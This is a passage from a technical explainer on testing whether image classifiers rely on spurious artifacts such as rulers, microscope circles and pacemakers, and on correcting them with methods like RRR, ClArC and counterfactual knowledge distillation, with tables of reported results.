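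An incomplete mask causes the opposite problem from one that spills over the lesion. The masks for the microscope circle cover only its edge, so filling in the masked area would leave most of the black region in the image. If the model's errors remained, the analyst could wrongly conclude that the artifact didn't cause them. Recalculating the bias score after the removal would reveal that part of the artifact was still there.

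When the artifact is raised brightness, the analyst can lower the brightness of the whole image without using a mask. As a control, the analyst can make an unrelated change of similar size, such as a shift in contrast.

### Counting necessity and sufficiency on the same errors

The two tests can give different results for the same artifact. The next table shows invented numbers for 100 photographs of harmless moles, each with a ruler, that a network has labelled "melanoma". The analyst removes the ruler from each photograph, then pastes it into a photograph of a different mole that the network had classified correctly.

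| Invented example | Pasted ruler causes the error | Pasted ruler does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the ruler repairs the error | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Removing the ruler does not | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

In 42 cases, removing the ruler corrects the error, and adding the same ruler to a photograph of another mole causes the error there. In 18, removing the ruler corrects the error, but adding it to another photograph has no effect, perhaps because the ruler changes the prediction only when the mole already looks suspicious. In 23, adding the ruler to another photograph can cause the error, but removing it from the original does not correct it. These original photographs may contain a second cue, such as ink, so the analyst should remove both cues together before ruling out the ruler. In the remaining 17, neither test shows that the error depends on the ruler.

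Controls reduce these figures. Suppose that covering a random region of the same size repairs 10 of the 100 errors. If such accidental repairs are equally likely whether or not the ruler matters, the share of errors that need the ruler is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.56$$

If pasted plain skin causes 5 errors, the same correction lowers sufficiency from 0.65 to 0.63. The correction applies to the whole group and does not show which of the 60 repairs were accidental. To check a single photograph, the analyst has to repeat the removal with different fills and several control regions.

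### Testing inside the network

Latent tests change the activations instead of the image, so they need no pasting or painting. TCAV, the simplest, gives the share of images whose class score slopes upwards along the concept direction. Pahde and colleagues calculate it over images that contain the artifact and report its distance from one half:

$$\Delta\text{TCAV} = |\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$$

A ΔTCAV of 0 is meant to indicate that the model does not rely on the artifact, because the direction then raises the class score as often as it lowers it. But ΔTCAV is also 0 if the slope of the class score along the direction is strongly positive for half of the images and strongly negative for the rest, even though every prediction then depends on the artifact. If the slope is exactly zero for every image, no image counts as positive and ΔTCAV takes its maximum of 0.5, wrongly suggesting strong reliance.

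In practice, ΔTCAV does not track how much an artifact reduces accuracy. Among the ResNet50 networks, it was lowest for the microscope circle (0.17, compared with 0.30 for the timestamp and 0.33 for brightness), even though the circle caused by far the largest loss of accuracy.

Pahde and colleagues retrained the transformers with a penalty on the slope, and the average slope for the timestamp fell from 0.45 to 0.00. Accuracy on images with timestamps stayed at 0.42. The slope measures the effect of only a small step, and *h* may capture the timestamp's effect poorly, so a TCAV result near zero is weak evidence that a network ignores an artifact.

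A larger step solves part of this problem. The analyst moves the activations along the direction until the bias score matches a typical value, then lets the remaining layers finish the calculation:

$$a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)\,h, \qquad \gamma(x) = \frac{\bar{s} - s(x)}{h \cdot h}$$

*s̄* is the average bias score of images without the artifact when simulating removal, and of images with the artifact when simulating insertion. Applying the same operation to every image can serve as a permanent correction.

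In the earlier two-channel example, *h* was (0.9, −0.1), the pooled activations were 4 and 2, and the bias score was 3.4. If the average score for clean images is 0.1, then *γ* is about −4.02, and the activations become 0.38 and 2.40. This removes most of the timestamp channel's activation but also raises the tissue channel's by a fifth, so if the class output changes, some of the change may come from the tissue channel.

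When analysts insert the artifact themselves, they can compare the moved activations with those of the original image. Images with real artifacts usually have no artifact-free version, so a latent test works best as a check on an image-level test.

### Generating counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of an image with some specific change. One method is to search for the smallest change that flips the network's prediction. If the change that flips "melanoma" to "benign" erases the ruler and leaves the lesion alone, the network depends on the ruler, at least in that image. But several different changes may flip the same prediction, so the network may still depend on the ruler even if the search finds a change that alters the lesion.

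How realistic the edited image should be depends on its purpose. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a method that uses the classifier's explanations instead of an image generator. It argues that, for auditing a model, an image that stays close to the original but that the classifier assigns to the other class is more informative than the most realistic one. However, if a faint, meaningless pattern causes the change in class, the analyst would still have little to interpret.

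*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) changes the artifact and measures how the prediction responds. Its method, FastDiME, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. FastDiME adds noise to a radiograph until the details blur, then removes the noise step by step. At each step, a separate classifier that detects pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. From halfway through, FastDiME also marks the pixels that have changed most and restores the original everywhere else. The editing doesn't use the network being tested, which avoids the circularity of the pasted crops.

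Weng and colleagues trained three networks for each artifact, with the artifact in 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased training images. The 50% version was balanced, so the artifact offered no shortcut. The table gives the average change in the network's confidence that the disease was present after the edit.

| Artifact and disease | Diseased images with artifact | Change, ignoring sign | Fall after removal | Rise after adding |
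|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The balanced networks are the most important part of this table. Editing pacemakers still changed the balanced network's confidence by 0.12, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out and were probably side effects of the editing. The fall in confidence after removal clearly separates the balanced network (−0.01) from the other one (0.14), while the size of the change differs little between them (0.12 and 0.15).

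Removing chest drains had little effect even on the most biased network, while adding them had a large effect. Incomplete removal may partly explain this difference. FastDiME shifted the pacemaker detector's confidence by 0.76 on average but the drain detector's by only 0.22, so many drains may have remained partly visible. A small effect is good evidence that a network doesn't rely on an artifact only if the edit has removed the artifact.

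An image editor can also learn the spurious correlation it is meant to test. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts often appear together in its training data, removing a pacemaker may also shrink the heart. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the pacemaker detector only on diseased patients and limiting the edited area, but some edits still changed more than they should have. According to *RoentMod* (2025), one earlier approach that edits chest radiographs from written instructions produced hallucinations, and its evaluation did not include radiologists.

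Generated images are particularly useful for testing properties that no mask can cover. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, changed whether an X-ray appeared to have been taken from the front or the back. They trained ten networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using data with an increasingly strong link between fluid and view. As the link grew stronger, the share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would have revealed little of this problem.

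The 11% came from the network trained without the link, and again serves as a baseline for side effects. In a separate check of the generator, a classifier recovered the original fluid label in 73% of images after the generator changed the view, compared with 81% after it changed the patient's sex. Either the generator disturbed some signs of fluid, or this classifier was sensitive to the view. Xing and colleagues also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the image and the properties they change, and they expect real data to violate this assumption.

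### Scoring concepts by probability of sufficiency

Changing one property should sometimes change others. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are less mobile and more often have their X-rays taken lying down, so increasing the fluid could reasonably change the view too. The framework of Bjøru and colleagues includes such links in the score.

It has three parts: the classifier *h*, a causal model of how concepts affect one another, and a generator *α* that produces an image from a list of concepts. To score a change to concept *c* in image *x*, the framework considers every combination *d* of values that the affected concepts could take, generates the image for each, and adds up the probabilities of those that give the new label *y′*:

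$$P(y' \mid do(c), x) = \sum_d P(d \mid do(c), x)\;\mathbb{1}[h(\alpha(c, d, r)) = y']$$

Here *r* is everything the change does not affect, and the last factor is 1 if the classifier predicts *y′* and 0 otherwise. A timestamp affects no other concept, so the sum has a single term, and the calculation reduces to inserting the timestamp and checking the prediction.

Bjøru and colleagues tried the framework on celebrity portraits, with a classifier that labels people "young" or "old". When they made one woman look old without grey hair or glasses, the label stayed "young", but adding either one changed it to "old". The probability of sufficiency was 0.121, which is the chance that ageing would have given her grey hair, glasses or both. A model that treated the concepts as independent gave 0, because it included only the image without grey hair or glasses. Over the whole test set, grey hair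 alone changed "young" to "old" in 32% of cases, and glasses alone did so in 0.2%.

The score can differ greatly from TCAV, as a second classifier, for attractiveness, shows. Among women the classifier had labelled unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 out of 1. Among the young women in that group, generating a version of the image with arched eyebrows changed the label in only 3.4% of cases. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction had picked up other features that go with arched eyebrows. The two numbers also measure different things, since a small move along the TCAV direction can raise the classifier's output for "attractive" in every image but rarely change the label.

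The result is only as good as its assumptions:

- The causal model is correct, and no hidden cause affects several concepts at once. For the portraits, a language model helped to choose the direction of the causal links.
- The listed concepts include those that matter to the classifier, and are independent of everything left off the list.
- The generator changes the chosen concepts and nothing else.

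The last two are doubtful in the demonstration. The generator worked from the original image instead of separating out the unlisted information, and its grey-haired portraits were visibly worse, which may have contributed to the 32%. The classifier, the generator and part of the causal model were also learned from the same data. If rulers and ink always appeared together and only "ruler" was on the list, the generator could learn to draw both whenever it was told to add a ruler, and the test would attribute the ink's effect to the ruler.

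When the data do not fully determine the causal model, the framework can return a range. For the woman's portrait, the range was 0.121 to 0.138. For rare combinations of concepts, it can extend from 0 to 1, and two models that fit the data equally well can give opposite explanations.

### A protocol for blaming an artifact

1. Choose the artifact, the wrong label and the set of errors before testing. Use images that played no part in learning the concept direction.
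2. Outline the artifact by hand in at least a few dozen images, and use those outlines for cutting and covering.
3. Add the artifact to correctly classified images of other classes, away from the lesion. Paste plain patches of the same shape as a control, and report the false positive rate for both.
4. Remove the artifact from the misclassified images with at least two kinds of fill. Confirm that the bias score has dropped, and count only labels that become correct.
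5. Cover control regions of the same size and shape in the same images, and count those repairs too.
6. Where removal fails, remove the other known artifacts at the same time.
7. Repeat the comparison with a latent test or generated images. If the results disagree, look for leftover traces of the artifact and for unintended changes to the lesion.
8. Match the claim to the evidence. Step 3 supports "this artifact can cause the error", and steps 4 and 5 support "it caused about this share of the errors". Blame a single error on the artifact only if removal repairs that image with every fill and the control regions do not.

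## Correcting the model with the masks, and what the result shows

Analysts can also use the masks to retrain the network to ignore the masked pixels. If this corrects its errors on images with the artifact, and the same amount of ordinary training does not, that is further evidence that the artifact caused the errors. A failed correction is much weaker evidence that the artifact did not cause them, because the correction method may be at fault.

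### Penalising the masked pixels

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_p \left( m_p\, \frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_p} \right)^2$$

Here *m_p* is the mask's weight at pixel *p*, and the derivative measures how fast the log of the network's output changes when that pixel changes. The penalty is zero if small changes inside the mask have no effect on the output. The penalty doesn't apply to pixels outside the mask, so the network can still use them.

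The setting *λ* balances the two goals. If it is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the network can lose valid features as well. There is no safe default. Pahde and colleagues chose *λ* on validation images, and the best values for RRR ranged from 500 to 500,000 depending on the network and the artifact.

Gradients vary a lot from image to image. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues therefore replaced the squared penalty with a cosine similarity:

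$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = \frac{|\nabla_x f(x)| \cdot M}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|\,\|M\|}$$

where *M* is the binary mask and *f(x)* is now the score of the predicted class. This version is more stable, but it measures only how much of the network's sensitivity lies inside the mask. A network can lower it by becoming more sensitive to the rest of the image, without becoming any less sensitive to the artifact.

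### How exact the mask has to be

The 2025 work on medical images compared three kinds of mask: soft masks from concept heatmaps, binary masks made from them with Otsu's method, and the true region that the experimenters filled. The uncorrected networks in the table also received extra training, but without the penalty. Artifact relevance comes from class heatmaps.

| Network and mask | Circle: clean accuracy | Circle: biased accuracy | Circle: artifact relevance | Timestamp: biased accuracy |
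|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, uncorrected | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| VGG16, soft | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| VGG16, binary | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| VGG16, true region | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50, uncorrected | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50, soft | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50, binary | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| ResNet50, true region | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

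The computed masks for the microscope circle marked little more than its edge. Yet correcting VGG16 with the binary masks worked as well as using the true region. To correct the model, a mask apparently has to cover the pixels the network responds to, but it can miss most of the object.

In ResNet50, using the true region scored 7 or 8 points higher than using the computed masks, but lost 3 points on clean images. Even this perfect mask recovered only 0.23 of the 0.59 lost to the circle, so most of the remaining loss cannot come from errors in the masks. Using soft or binary masks made little difference here. Binary masks scored 3 points higher in VGG16 and 1 point lower in ResNet50, and the comparison has no error ranges to show whether these differences are real.

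These results may overstate how well imprecise masks work. The circle surrounds the lesion, so a mask over the circle's edge doesn't cover the medical evidence. A ruler mask that spilled over a mole would penalise the network for relying on the mole. Another useful test would be to penalise an arbitrary region of the same size. If that also corrected some errors, part of the improvement would come from the penalty itself, regardless of where it was applied.

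### Correcting with the direction alone

RRR cannot correct for raised brightness because there is no region to mask. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Anders and colleagues started, uses the concept direction instead of a mask and needs only a yes-or-no artifact label for each image.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) makes the latent test from the previous section permanent. As the network runs, P-ClArC moves every image's activations along the concept direction until the bias score matches the average for images without the artifact. Activations along this direction then no longer show the later layers whether the artifact was present. The projection requires no training.

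Augmentive ClArC instead gives every image the average bias score of images *with* the artifact, then fine-tunes the later layers. Since every image now seems to have a timestamp, the timestamp no longer helps separate the classes.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer and colleagues, moves the idea of RRR from pixels to activations. Its penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = \left( \nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot h \right)^2$$

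where *f̃* is the part of the network above the chosen layer and *h* is the direction. The bracket is the same slope that TCAV uses, so training pushes the slope towards zero. The layers up to and including the chosen one have to stay fixed, because otherwise the artifact's direction could drift away from *h* during training. The penalty can also apply to one class only. That matters when a feature is spurious for one class and valid for another.

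The next table gives accuracy in the 2025 experiments, first on clean images and then on images with the microscope circle. The vision transformer is in the last column.

| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.27 |
| RRR, true region | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.31 |
| P-ClArC | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
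| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.30 |

No method was best in every case. In ResNet50, penalizing one direction worked far better than penalizing exactly the right pixels, while in VGG16 and the transformer, penalizing the pixels worked better. For raised brightness, RR-ClArC increased accuracy on the brightened radiographs from 0.53 to 0.82 in VGG16 and from 0.44 to 0.79 in ResNet50, but only from 0.25 to 0.31 in the transformer.

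A direction can produce an accurate heatmap and still be unsuitable for these methods. Dreyer and colleagues compared directions from several linear classifiers with a direction based on covariance, which is parallel to the difference of means. For an inserted timestamp, the concept heatmaps for all the directions highlighted the right place. But in VGG16, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the true average change in activations, while the classifiers' directions were below 0.6. An analyst who picked a direction by its heatmap could easily correct the model poorly, even with a good mask.

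### Harm to valid features

P-ClArC reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 0.85 to 0.42. The corrected network did worse on images without the circle than on images with it.

This can happen in the two-channel timestamp example, where the direction was (0.9, −0.1) and the average bias score of clean images was 0.1. Suppose an image without a timestamp has activations of 0 in the timestamp channel and 5 in the tissue channel, which gives it a bias score of −0.5. Raising the score to 0.1 changes the activations to about 0.66 and 4.93, so the correction adds a trace of timestamp to an image that had none.

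P-ClArC would not affect clean images if they all had the same bias score, but Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues found in *Reactive Model Correction* that their scores differ. In a network trained on skin lesions, clean images varied considerably along the direction for light reflections, and those with pale skin or white patches scored high. White patches may be useful for diagnosis, and removing the direction also removes some of the information about them.

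To fix this, they apply the projection only when a condition holds, for example when a detector finds the artifact in the image, when the network predicts the class linked to the artifact, or both. Otherwise the activations pass through unchanged. The condition on the predicted class handles features that are spurious for only one class. For example, the stripes on hurdles are a shortcut for "horse", but the network needs stripes to recognise a zebra.

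On the original skin images, Bareeva and colleagues removed the directions for band-aids, skin markers and reflections together. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Reactive, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

The damage grows with the number of artifacts. When the group removed ten directions from a VGG16 trained on ten classes of computer-generated birds, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 4.6%, which is worse than guessing. The reactive version kept accuracy at 91.8%.

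The right condition for triggering the correction depends on the case. In another experiment with birds, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the images of one class and relabelled those images as the other class. The box's direction overlapped with genuine features of that other class. Triggering the correction by predicted class therefore applied it to exactly the clean images it would harm, and ResNet18's accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. When a detector for the box triggered the correction instead, accuracy on clean images was 97.6%.

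The reactive version protects images without the artifact, but it does not protect the valid features of images that contain it. If it fails to detect the artifact, the model can still use the shortcut. In the 2025 experiments, it kept VGG16 at 0.84 on clean skin images, but it scored 0.59 on images with the circle, barely above plain P-ClArC's 0.58. Pahde and colleagues attribute the limited improvement to the lack of training, because the network does not learn a good strategy when a bad one is removed.

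### When relevance and behaviour part

After a correction, researchers usually report accuracy on images with the artifact and the share of class relevance that still falls on it. Accuracy often doesn't rise as that share shrinks, although one would expect it to. All figures below are percentages, before and after the correction.

| Network, artifact and correction | Artifact relevance | Accuracy on images with the artifact |
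|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, inserted text, augmentive ClArC | 63.9 / 65.6 | 30.2 / 79.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, inserted text, RRR | 63.9 / 24.6 | 30.2 / 65.9 |
| VGG16, inserted text, RRR | 76.3 / 12.0 | 19.1 / 32.4 |
| ResNet50, microscope circle, RRR with true region | 55 / 53 | 28 / 51 |
| VGG16, green box, P-ClArC | 22.7 / 11.8 | 27.3 / 0.0 |

The first three rows are from *Reveal to Revise*. Augmentive ClArC repaired most of EfficientNet's errors but left the heatmaps unchanged. RRR removed more than half of the relevance from the text but repaired fewer errors, so judging the two corrected networks by their heatmaps would have led to choosing the worse one.

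Pahde and colleagues suggest that augmentive ClArC does not penalise use of the artifact and instead encourages the network to develop other strategies. A small example makes the point more exact. Let *T* be 1 if a timestamp is present, and let *Z* be positive for diseased tissue and negative for healthy tissue. Before correction the two class scores are

$$\text{disease} = 3T + Z, \qquad \text{no disease} = -Z$$

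For a healthy image with a timestamp (*T* = 1, *Z* = −1), the "disease" score is 2 and the "no disease" score is 1, so the network is wrong. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3*T* to the "no disease" score as well. The scores become 2 and 4, the network is right, and the timestamp no longer affects the decision because it raises both scores equally. The heatmap for "disease" is still exactly the same, because a class heatmap explains only one score, while the label depends on the difference between scores. The heatmap for "no disease" now puts three-quarters of its relevance on the timestamp.

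The opposite failure is just as easy to build. Suppose the timestamp contributes

$$3 - \max(0,\; 3 - 10T)$$

to the "disease" score. This is 0 without a timestamp and 3 with one. But when the timestamp is there, the second term is switched off, and a slightly brighter or darker timestamp makes no difference. The gradient is zero, so RRR has nothing to penalise. LRP's basic rule also gives the timestamp no relevance, since the 3 comes from a constant.

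Nobody has shown that the networks in the table work like these examples. Pahde and colleagues have a simpler explanation for VGG16 and the inserted text. They retrained only the last dense layers, and the text's signal was so strong that this retraining was not enough for the network to learn another strategy. The network can lose some or all of its shortcut and still not have learned a better strategy.

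Either way, artifact relevance is a poor measure of reliance, especially when the correction penalizes a similar quantity during training. RRR reduces gradients inside the mask, and under LRP's basic rule relevance is the gradient times the pixel value, so a fall in relevance after RRR shows little more than that the training ran. The slope has the same problem after RR-ClArC. For the microscope circle in the transformer, it fell from 1.47 to 0.00 while accuracy barely changed. The insertion test is a better check because no penalty targets it during training.

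### Correcting several artifacts in turn

Real datasets have more than one artifact, and a network corrected for one might start relying on another. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used RRR with computed masks to correct a VGG16 for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. They kept each earlier penalty in place so that the network would not start using the earlier artifacts again.

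| Corrected so far | Accuracy with skin marker | Accuracy with band-aid | Accuracy with ruler | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 |
| Skin marker | 72.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 79.7 |
| All three | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 79.9 |

The band-aid and ruler penalties helped mainly with their own artifacts, which is some evidence that those masks identified the right features. The skin-marker penalty helped more with band-aids (1.1 points) than with skin markers (0.4), perhaps because the network's features for the two overlap. The gains are small, though. After three rounds, pasting in any of the artifacts still lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and part of that loss may come from pasted objects covering the lesion. Relevance again changed much more than accuracy, with the band-aids' share of relevance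 falling from 45.5% to 15.7% while accuracy rose 3 points.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Overlapping groups of authors ran all these experiments, most with thousands of training images. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and three other corrections under much harsher conditions. It left out RRR, so it tested the directions and the labels behind them but not the masks.

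There were five two-class tasks, each with one spurious feature:

- Squares: whether a small red square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
- Smiling: whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark.
- Blond: whether a celebrity is blond, with gender.
- Camelyon17: whether a tissue slide shows breast cancer, with the colour cast of the hospital's slides.
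- Follicles: whether an ovarian follicle is growing, with its size.

Each task has four groups of images, one for each combination of class and spurious feature. For every task except Follicles, Delzer and Bender made two datasets of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agreed with the class in 98% of the images, which left two minority groups with 8 training and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, only one class was unbalanced, so there was only one such group. Follicles kept its natural imbalance.

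A ResNet18 trained on symmetric Squares scored 97.5% on validation images but 51.1% on balanced test images. Its accuracy in its worst group was 1.8%. The study therefore evaluates networks by average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

Two of the added methods don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high losses. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works as follows:

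1. A diffusion model alters each image just enough to flip the network's prediction.
2. A teacher decides whether the true class has changed as well. If the person is still not smiling and only the watermark has become bolder, it has not.
3. Altered images of that second kind join the training data under their original label, which fills up the minority groups.
4. The network's last layer trains on the enlarged set.

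All the methods except CFKD need group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran the other four once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters relevance patterns. The table gives average group accuracy on test images in percent, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's labels where these were usable.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
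|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
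| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |
| Mean, true labels | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It was the only method that made much difference on Blond, where the spurious feature is a combination of many facial traits. On asymmetric Camelyon17, accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered slides looked plausible, but the two researchers lacked the pathology expertise to work out what had gone wrong.

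CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data. With four altered versions of each image, a real expert would have to judge 4,000 pictures for a dataset of 1,000. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. On the other hand, CFKD ran mostly on default settings, while the two ClArC methods used settings found through extensive searches.

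DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse 32 training images, most of which the network had already memorised, while its inventors recommend a balanced set of new images. It came second on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group. Unlike in the medical experiments, P-ClArC improved results on every dataset, probably because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the later layers after the projection.

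SpRAy was the least reliable part of the process. It gave nearly perfect labels for Squares but no usable ones for Blond. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the two researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps, knowing what they were looking for. Sometimes the maps showed a different feature, such as a black bar on a few tissue slides or the background colour of the portraits, which could be a real shortcut that nobody had planned. Finding such features is a success for an analyst looking for unknown artifacts, but it does not supply the labels that the correction needs.

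### Choosing settings with two validation images

Wrong labels do not explain all the differences in the table. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with one set and 86.8% with the other. Delzer and Bender trace much of this to model selection. They trained many versions of each corrected network, with different layers and penalties, and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation images.

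With two validation images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average across groups by 12.5 points. A network that is right half the time in both minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right, if its successes are independent. About six out of 100 such networks would do so, so a longer search is more likely to select a network that scored well by chance.

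The settings that did best on the validation images were not always the best on the test images. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, projecting after layer 1 worked best on the validation images, but projecting after layer 6 worked best on the test images. On Follicles, P-ClArC reached 76.6% with the SVM direction chosen on the validation images, but would have reached 81.1% with a difference-of-means direction. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of the 20 best candidates was about as good as the best network trained with true labels, but it ranked twelfth on the mislabelled validation images. The problem was smaller for methods with few settings to choose, such as Group DRO.

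Masks could help here, although the study did not try this. An analyst could cut out a band-aid, preferably along a hand-drawn outline, and paste it onto validation images of every class to make as many counterexamples as the selection needs. This would not work for gender or a colour cast.
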